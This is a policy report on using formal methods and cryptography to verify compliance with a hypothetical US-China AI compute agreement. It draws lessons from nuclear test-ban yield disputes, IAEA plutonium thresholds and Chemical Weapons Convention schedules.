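# Formal Methods for Verifying Compliance with International Agreements on AI

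## What it would mean to prove compliance with an AI agreement

An international agreement on AI would require or forbid certain actions by states and, through their laws, by the companies that build AI systems. Each party would want to know whether the others were complying. Arms-control specialists use "verification" to mean gathering evidence about another party's conduct and judging whether it fits the rules. Computer scientists use the same word to mean proving mathematically that a program, chip design or communication protocol meets a written statement of what it should do. This report calls the first compliance verification and the second formal verification. Formal methods are the techniques for stating requirements in mathematics and proving that a system meets them.

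The main reason to use formal methods in verifying AI agreements is to protect secrets. A human inspector who walks through a sensitive site remembers what is there. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that the parties can instead write code that passes on only the agreed result, and that both sides can read every byte of this code and prove it correct before it runs. No one can check an inspector this way. But the proof covers only the code. Whether a rival is keeping an agreement is a question about a whole country, and no one has a mathematical description of a country to prove things about. The practical question is therefore which parts of the inspector's job formal methods can take over.

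### A small specification and its proof

Suppose an AI developer lists its computing jobs and the number of arithmetic operations each one used, and a program must report whether the total exceeds a limit L. The specification is the exact statement to be proved. In this case, it could be that for every list of non-negative whole numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and every limit L, the program prints "over" if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > L and "within" otherwise.

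The program starts with a running total of zero. It goes down the list, adding each number to the total, and then compares the total with L.

To prove that the program meets the specification, it is enough to show that after k entries the running total equals x₁ + … + xₖ. This holds at the start, when k is zero, because the total is zero and so is the sum of no numbers. If it holds after k entries, the program next adds xₖ₊₁, making the total x₁ + … + xₖ + xₖ₊₁, so it also holds after k + 1 entries. It therefore holds at the end of a list of any length. The program then compares the true sum with L, as the specification requires.

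The proof covers every list, whereas running the program on a thousand sample lists would not have shown what it does on others. For real software, such proofs can run to many thousands of steps, and engineers check them with a separate program called a proof checker.

Two problems remain, and both recur at every stage of checking an agreement. The first is that the proof assumes whole numbers can be any size, while a computer typically stores a number in 64 bits, which can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The largest AI training runs use more than 10²⁵ operations. On such a run, an ordinary 64-bit counter would pass its maximum and restart from zero many times, and it might well end on a small number, causing the program to print "within". The proof would still be valid, but its assumption would be false for that machine. An engineer can fix this by adding the counter's size to the specification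 and proving the program again. The second problem is that a developer can leave its largest job off the list. The program would then correctly print "within" for the jobs listed, and no change to the program could fix the omission.

In many of an agreement's checks, one party would make a claim, such as "this run stayed below the limit", and the other would test it. A check is complete if every true claim passes, and sound if a false claim passes only with negligible probability, which in cryptography can mean odds like one in 2¹²⁸. A useful check needs both properties, since a check that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Between states, an unsound check lets violations through, while an incomplete one leads to accusations against a government that has kept its word.

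### A hypothetical agreement between the United States and China

To see where such proofs would fit, we need an agreement with definite terms. Daley (2026) supplies one in *Proving the Negative*, calling it a "deliberately demanding reference case". The agreement concerns training, the computation that sets a model's weights, which are the internal numbers that its behaviour depends on. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Developers do both on specialised chips, installed by the thousand in data centres. They measure the work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format these chips use.

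Under Daley's agreement, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. Failing to declare such a run or open it to monitoring would be a breach. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request access to a site if the evidence pointed to a violation there.

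The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is training but sets no caps, and Daley concedes that this is a weaker bargain than a limit on capabilities. He also says it would fail if a large enough lead in AI gave its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, because the country in front would have no reason to give warning, and verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint". A real version would also need the cooperation of other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. The case is therefore doubtful as a forecast of what Washington and Beijing will sign, but it is a very useful example because it is specific enough for us to ask who must reveal what, and to whom.

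### From obligation to verdict

Daley's agreement begins, as any would, with an obligation in ordinary language, that no large training run may take place without notice. Governments choose obligations for political reasons, and mathematics can only help them find what they have left vague. Writing this obligation exactly requires deciding which chips it covers, when a run begins, and what counts as monitoring.

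The answers yield a criterion, a rule that sorts conduct into permitted and prohibited by something measurable. Write C(r) for the computation used by a training run r, and T for the threshold. The criterion is that for every run r on covered chips, if C(r) > T, the responsible party declared r before it began and the secretariat monitored it. In this form, one can prove that the rule leaves no run unclassified and never classes the same run as both permitted and prohibited, but not that T is the right number or that computation is the right thing to count. The case for counting computation is empirical. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants states to halt the race to more powerful AI. MIRI's *Summary* of their 2024 paper calls training computation a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

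The words "for every run" make compliance harder to prove than a violation. An inspector can prove a violation by finding one undeclared run above T, but proving compliance would require accounting for all runs on all covered chips, including any chips that the other side has hidden. No cryptographic method can do this by itself, because it can only prove facts about computations that someone has submitted for proof.

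Cryptography can make the evidence much more reliable for the runs that a party does present. The basic tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one digit of the file gives an unrelated one. For the functions in standard use, nobody has published a practical way to find two files that share a string, but nobody has proved that no such way exists. People trust these functions because many attempts to break them have failed, and the guarantees that cryptographers build on them hold only if the functions are in fact secure.

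A laboratory can use a hash function to make a commitment, a string that fixes data now without revealing it. Suppose the laboratory closes a log of its chip use on 1 March. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and sends only this string to the secretariat. In June the secretariat asks for the log, and the laboratory hands over the file with its random number. The secretariat then computes the hash again. If the strings match, the log is the one from 1 March, because a laboratory that had rewritten it in May would have had to find a second file with the same hash. Without the random number, an inspector who knew that the log must be one of a thousand possible versions could hash all of them and see which one matched.

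A commitment stops a laboratory from changing its records later, but the records may already have been false when the laboratory committed to them on 1 March. To address this, Harack describes a design in which the hardware that runs the computation, rather than the laboratory, generates the commitments in a way that the inspector has reason to believe. Later the host (the party under inspection) brings its data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. There a program uses the commitments to confirm that these are the original data, runs the agreed tests on them and releases only the results. The inspector's tests also stay private, because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and a host who knew the questions beforehand could train a model to pass them.

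All of this shifts trust to the equipment. Formal verification has its most natural use here, because a chip design or a monitoring program can have a specification. But a proof about a design applies to an installed machine only if the machine follows the design and nobody has tampered with it. Chips now on sale give limited assurance of this. According to MIRI, their makers did not design the security features to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key (the secret number it uses to sign its reports) and using the key to fake the chip's location.

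Harack similarly thinks that confidential computing, a commercial technology that keeps a computation secret from others with access to the machine, is probably good enough to start with. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have used techniques of this kind to run mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. But those participants were cooperating, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on current versions to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break them.

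Someone must finally judge whether a party has complied, and the history of nuclear testing shows that this involves deciding how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

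Given a model of how a cheat would behave, a statistician can calculate how much more likely seven inspections are to catch a violation than three. Governments have to decide whether the extra assurance is worth four more visits by foreign inspectors. Daley thinks that decision is harder for AI, where each gain in assurance may expose more secrets. Under his agreement, the parties would settle beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would leave less to argue about after an alarm, but people would still have to decide whether the evidence meets the standard, and a warning that arrived after the run had finished might be of little use.

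### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Actual diplomacy has produced much less than Daley's reference case. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and that the US kept chip export controls out of the talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the AI discussion in that round of trade talks as the two sides' first under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

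Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up the incident channel. Their announcements differ slightly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers to an AI dialogue and puts the next round in November. These differences may be harmless. Stan also notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. This gap is more serious because it leaves the governments with no criterion for when their obligation to talk applies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which suggests that Washington has little interest in a joint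 secretariat.

In a November 10 speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

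Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions a completed session of the dialogue, a working alert channel or any way to check the military promise. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

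Britain has a broader proposal. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
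- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to verification. It provides for an inspector, but the inspector would examine companies, not governments, and "managing those risks" is still too vague to measure. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, which may define the phrase more precisely.

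No agreement known to be in force in early December 2026 both limits AI development and gives one party the right to check another. The detailed schemes for verification come from researchers. Scher and Thiergart examined three possible goals for an agreement: tracking AI chips, confirming that data centres are not doing large-scale training, and certifying tests of finished models. According to MIRI, inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost at once with present technology, but chips that reliably report on their own use need further work. Some draft treaties from outside government specify a threshold for computation. Daley's draft leaves the threshold open, so a government would have to set the number before adopting it.

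## How nuclear and chemical treaties turned obligations into numbers

Since the 1960s, negotiators of nuclear and chemical treaties have argued over how many sites inspectors may visit in a year, how large a nuclear test may be, how much missing plutonium should raise an alarm, and how many tonnes of a chemical a factory may make without reporting it. Few of these numbers came directly from a calculation. After agreeing on a number, states often argued about how to measure one another's compliance with it.

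### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963, after long negotiations, Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. In August 1960, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow had offered three and the Americans had suggested 20. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts, and the Americans came down to ten and then to seven. In April 1963 the Western ambassadors in Moscow proposed a total for several years instead of an annual number. A news report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* puts their offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or a little more than four a year.

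The value of an inspection quota depended on how many seismic events each year could have been either earthquakes or explosions. In an invented example, seismologists cannot classify 70 events in a year, and one of them is a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a one in ten chance of finding it, and three would have about a one in 23 chance. If better instruments cut the number of unclassified events to 20, three inspections would have about a one in seven chance, which is better than seven inspections with the old instruments.

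Seismology was improving during the talks. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, reports Washington's argument that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of under five kilotons, but adds that recent advances in detection made the American demand look unwarranted. Kennedy administration officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Since the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, the superpowers moved their testing underground. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that the test treaties signed up to then had not led to a decline in the number of tests.

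### The 150-kiloton limit

The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground tests to a maximum yield of 150 kilotons. That is equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT, or about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts the origin of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Gregory van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Christopher Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned overnight that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept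 nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

The limit also took effect only in 1976, which left both sides almost two years to test larger warheads. Designers cannot predict a yield exactly, so an understanding attached to the treaty, which officials called the "whoops" clause, allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

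The treaty limited yield, but distant stations record only the shaking of the ground. Seismologists therefore had to work out the yield in two steps. They first measured the P wave, the compression wave that arrives first, and computed its magnitude:

m_b = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, and C corrects for distance. They averaged the result over many stations. They then converted magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to past explosions of known size:

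m_b = a + b log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are constants. The American constants came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and the US government kept the values it used secret. Scientists later published their own. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these for well-coupled explosions in Nevada and at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan:

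- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀(Y)
- Semipalatinsk: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

The sites differ because the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a P wave's energy, while the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbs less. For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, the formulas give a magnitude of 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk.

Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, that small gap causes a large error in the inferred yield. Suppose two sites share the same b but differ by an offset d, so that a test of yield Y at the second site has magnitude a + d + b log₁₀(Y). An analyst who ignores the offset subtracts a, divides by b and gets log₁₀(Y) + d/b, which overstates the yield by a factor of 10^(d/b). With d = 0.4 and b = 0.75, this factor is 10^0.533, or about 3.4, so a lawful 150-kiloton test appears to be about 510 kilotons.

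The estimate also depends on the slope. With Nevada's b of 0.81, the same test comes out at about 470 kilotons. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives another pair of formulas, with constants of 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.77 for Kazakhstan, which put the test at about 420 kilotons. On any of these figures, a country testing at the limit would appear to be flagrantly violating it.

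### The charge that Moscow was cheating

American scientists had seen this error before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

Yet when the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction for the difference between the sites, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine say the panel did this deliberately, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. A smaller correction makes a violation less likely to go unnoticed, but it also raises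 the false alarm rate, the share of lawful tests that look illegal.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, put the official correction at 0.2 magnitude units and the true offset for Semipalatinsk at about 0.45. Their main evidence came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface. The hot rock under Nevada hardly affects the long-period Rayleigh waves that seismologists use to measure explosions. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada P-wave formula gave yields three to four times higher than the Rayleigh waves did. A separate comparison of P-wave travel times also pointed to 0.45. If that figure is right, the official correction was 0.25 units too small, enough (with b = 0.75) to make a 150-kiloton test look larger than 300 kilotons.

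From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Its supporters were suspicious of the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that the Carter administration introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that tests of around 300 kilotons then counted as compliant. The timing does look convenient, but Longshot had exposed the problem more than a decade earlier, and geology gives an independent reason for the correction.

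A second confusion concerned random error. Officials described American estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300, as if a country could cheat anywhere within that range. But a country that tested at 300 kilotons would have less than one chance in 40 of a reading as low as 150. Even at 200 kilotons, only about one reading in five would be at or below the 150-kiloton limit. If the errors were independent, the chance of three such readings in a row would be under one in a hundred.

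A few readings above the limit did not prove a breach. If a country tests exactly at a limit, measurement error will put roughly half the estimates above it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200, with best estimates above 150 kilotons. It found about as many American ones when it applied the same methods to US tests, and it concluded that the Soviet pattern was consistent with compliance.

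Even with the full correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh got an average of about 175 kilotons for five of the largest Soviet tests, which fit the defenders' case less well. They thought the rock at the site or slight errors in the formula might explain this, and that it did not necessarily mean cheating. Exceeding the limit by 25 kilotons was in any case much less serious than exceeding it by 150.

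Combining independent measurements could have narrowed the uncertainty in yield estimates. If Z measurements each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of two each would give about 1.5. But combining measurements reduces only random error. Removing the systematic offset required an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

The treaty's protocol had provided for this by requiring each side to hand over data on two past tests for each geologically distinct testing area, but only after ratification. In the 1980s, senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately, so the Soviet Union did not hand over the data that might have reassured them until June 1988. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields that the other reported.

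### The joint experiment of 1988

The Joint Verification Experiment supplied that check. The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side's scientists measured the yield at the other's test site. The American technique, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield.

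The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons and claimed it was accurate to a factor of 1.3. But a one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the device could shift the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons, and the method was no use against secret tests, because someone had to drill the hole for the cable beforehand.

The Nevada test then embarrassed the United States. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department declared the test within the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS replied that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured it at 140 kilotons, as planned. A true yield of 140 kilotons would have been well within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. But the United States had been forced to explain, as the Soviet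 Union had for years, that a reading above the limit was not a violation.

The experiment settled how to convert seismic magnitude to yield, because scientists could now compare measured yields at both sites with the seismic magnitudes of the same explosions. The National Research Council reports that the results validated the separate formulas that seismologists had already worked out for Nevada and Semipalatinsk, and counts this among the triumphs of American monitoring research. The experiment could not prove that every earlier Soviet test had been lawful, but it removed the main reason for suspecting violations. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" breaches. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification protocols, that September.

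The 1974 negotiators set an exact limit without agreeing on the instrument, formula or constants for applying it. An agreement that counts an AI developer's computation would need to include its counting method from the start. Both sides would also need to exchange calibration data when they sign, before either has made an accusation it must defend. Even in 1988 the data did not become fully public, because Washington refused to release the Soviet yields, reportedly against Moscow's wishes, so outside scientists could not check the calibration.

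### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to detect any diversion of material to weapons. Its standard agreement with states promises timely detection of the loss of "significant quantities", a term the agency had to define. It chose roughly the amount with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures help determine how many items inspectors sample and how often they visit.

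The agency traced the numbers to a 1967 United Nations document, and a standing group of experts recommended them. They are for a country's first bomb and include material lost in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, so 8 kilograms is enough for about one such bomb, allowing for waste.

*The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), by the physicist Thomas Cochran and his NRDC colleague Christopher Paine, argued that the figure was far too high. They calculated that the Nagasaki design with only 3 kilograms of plutonium would still explode with a force of one kiloton, enough to devastate a city centre, and that a more advanced design could do the same with 1 kilogram. The United States had tested weapons with very small cores in 1951. Cochran and Paine also objected to the allowance for waste, since a bomb-maker can recover much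 of what it loses, and noted that a state could take a little from each of several plants. They proposed 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 for uranium-235, and noted that American regulators already applied their strictest security rules to 2 kilograms of plutonium.

An example in their report shows how the choice of significant quantity affects when inspectors act. A fuel factory handles about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year, and each year about 15 kilograms stick in its pipes and machines. The operator can measure this residue only to within 10 percent, so the uncertainty is 1.5 kilograms after one year and 7.5 kilograms after five. With a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, inspectors would become seriously concerned only after about five years, but with 1 kilogram, they would have to ask the plant to shut down for cleaning within the first year.

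The IAEA's head of safeguards replied formally in September 1994. He conceded that the figures rested on analyses more than 25 years old, but said that repeated reviews had found too little reason to change them after considering the mass needed, the isotopes, access to weapons technology and the cost of inspection. He also said that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, and that this chance rises gradually with the amount, with no sharp jump at 8 kilograms.

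The agency's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states", he said, and a lower threshold could easily double the $68 million that the agency spent each year on inspections.

Outside experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium figure. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it should fall to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapon design at Los Alamos, called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He argued that a skilled designer might manage with less material, but it was unclear that terrorists could. An executive at a plutonium-processing company suspected the NRDC of wanting to shut her industry down.

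Kyd's admission makes 8 kilograms hard to defend as an estimate of how much plutonium a bomb needs, though the figure is easier to defend as a target for inspectors with a limited budget. Because the agency uses the same figure for both purposes, a journalist who reads that police have seized 4 kilograms of plutonium may conclude that the public was never in danger. The agency could have published separate figures for the hazard and the inspection goal, but it has kept the single one.

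### Chemicals by structure, weight and concentration

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most detailed of these treaties. It has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons or as ingredients for them. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Schedules 2 and 3 cover dual-use chemicals, and industry uses those in Schedule 3 on a larger scale.

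Some entries in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules name a single chemical, and others define a family by its structure. The first entry in Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agent sarin, fixes a core of phosphorus, oxygen and fluorine atoms and allows two parts of the molecule to vary. One can be any of four small carbon groups, and the other any simple carbon chain or ring with up to ten carbon atoms. There are 879 possible chains, ignoring mirror images, so combined with the four groups they give more than 3,500 molecules before counting the rings. Chemists have never made most of these molecules, so a list of names would have missed them, and a weapon-maker could have evaded such a list by adding one carbon atom.

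A family of chemicals also has limits. A molecule with a chain of eleven carbon atoms, for example, falls outside the sarin entry. The drafters therefore added a much broader family to Schedule 2, which covers the longer versions under lighter rules.

The next set of numbers concerns weight. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and only for research, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. For the others, the amount that a plant handles in a year determines whether it must report and whether inspectors may make routine visits:

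| Chemical | Plant must declare above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic agents in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers chemicals outside the schedules, the fourth category mentioned in FindLaw's guide for American companies, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. This category is meant to cover factories that could switch to making weapons. For an unscheduled chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, the duty to declare begins at 30 tonnes.

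Many factories handle scheduled chemicals only in mixtures, and the treaty did not specify how dilute a mixture must be to be exempt from declaration. In 2000 the member states exempted mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. They did not agree on a limit for the toxic agents in Schedule 2 until 2009. Mixtures containing up to 1 percent of these agents are exempt, and the limit rises to 10 percent if the plant's yearly total stays below the level that triggers inspection.

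Rules like these are easy to apply but sometimes give odd results. A plant that produces 400 tonnes of a mixture containing 29 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical makes 116 tonnes of the chemical and need not declare it, while a plant that produces 100 tonnes at 31 percent makes only 31 tonnes and must declare it. The exemption makes some sense because recovering a chemical from a dilute mixture takes work, but someone who wanted to avoid attention could choose a process that yields a more dilute mixture.

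### A ban by purpose

The schedules determine what states must report and what inspectors routinely see, but not what counts as a chemical weapon. The convention's definition covers every toxic chemical and its ingredients, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

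Chlorine, for example, is in none of the schedules, because it is widely used to treat water and make plastics. It still counts as a chemical weapon under the convention when someone intends to gas people with it, so its absence from the schedules is no defense. In 2021 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on the town of Saraqib.

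The criterion closes every gap in the schedules, including those nobody has discovered, because it depends on intent. No instrument measures intent. The wording on types and quantities helps somewhat, since an inspector can compare a stockpile with what a water plant needs, but someone still has to judge a government's purposes from indirect evidence. The convention also allows a challenge inspection of almost any site, though no member has ever requested one.

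### Software that reads the schedules

Deciding whether a molecule belongs to a scheduled family is a much better task for a computer. A customs officer usually sees only a name on a shipping document, but one chemical can have many names, and a new member of a family may have no registry number. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (Costanzi, 2021) proposed a program that would turn any name or registry number into a molecular structure and compare it with the control lists.

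Costanzi et al. (2023) described a working prototype of software that checks chemicals against control lists. They argued that such software would let officials handle families of chemicals where lists still name single ones, as many entries do on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting states. American University has since released a free version by Costanzi, called CMF-CW, which checks a substance against that list, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and a munitions list.

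A computer can represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and a family entry as a condition on that graph. For the sarin entry, a program could look for the phosphorus atom, check what is attached to it and count the carbon atoms in each branch. A molecule has finitely many atoms, so the search always ends with a yes or a no, even for a substance that nobody has made. The OPCW's *Scheduled Chemicals Database* (2022), by contrast, grows as states declare new chemicals, so finding a substance there is good evidence that the schedules cover it, but not finding it is little evidence that they don't.

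This is close to the kind of specification that formal verification starts from. An engineer could write the family entries in a mathematical language and try to prove that the program applies them correctly to every possible molecule. The engineer would soon find questions that the diplomats had not answered, such as whether a scheduled chemical remains the same chemical when its hydrogen is replaced with a heavier isotope. The OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended treating it as the same, but the wording of the schedules does not settle the question. Even a correct program would return "not listed" for chlorine, regardless of what the sender planned to do with it.

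### Novichok and the first change to the schedules

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The general purpose criterion already made it illegal as a weapon, but the schedules did not list it, so no plant had a specific duty to declare it.

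The convention has a faster route for technical changes of this kind than for ordinary amendments, which need a special conference where no state votes against them, followed by ratifications. To change a schedule, a member sends a proposal to the OPCW, whose executive council makes a recommendation. If no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If one does, the full conference of members decides.

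The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the treaty's schedules. Russia objected and made its own proposal. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, the Russian one after revision. The changes, the first ever made to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. One drawback is that anyone can learn from a public list of nerve agents which molecules work.

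Russia and its accusers could agree on the entries because an entry identifies a molecule, not who used it. The American dispute over Soviet tests had lasted so long partly because an official who accepted the full correction to the formula had to withdraw most of the charges against the Soviet Union. An AI agreement could borrow the chemical treaty's arrangement, with thresholds and measuring methods in a technical annex that members can revise quickly, and a broader prohibition in the main text for conduct that the annex has missed. The IAEA's experience suggests that an easy revision procedure may not be enough. The agency could have lowered its 8-kilogram figure without amending any treaty, but its member states did not want to pay for the extra inspections.

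## Defining a violation by the amount of computation

An agreement on AI needs a quantity to limit, just as the 1974 nuclear test treaty limited explosive yield. Most proposals would limit training computation, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about the same number of points to a model's score.

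Computation is also easier to observe than the other things that make a model capable. Training data and algorithms fit on a portable drive, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. A developer has to reserve those chips, so it knows before a run begins roughly how much computation the run will use. Inspectors cannot test a model's capabilities until the model exists, which may be too late.

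### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two methods of counting computation to determine whether the EU's AI Act applies to them.

One method starts from the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer uses each of the model's weights in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, so training costs about six operations per weight per token:

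C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights, which developers also call parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The total is therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This formula assumes that the model uses every parameter on every token. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, an inspector who puts the larger number into the formula will get a count 15 times too high.

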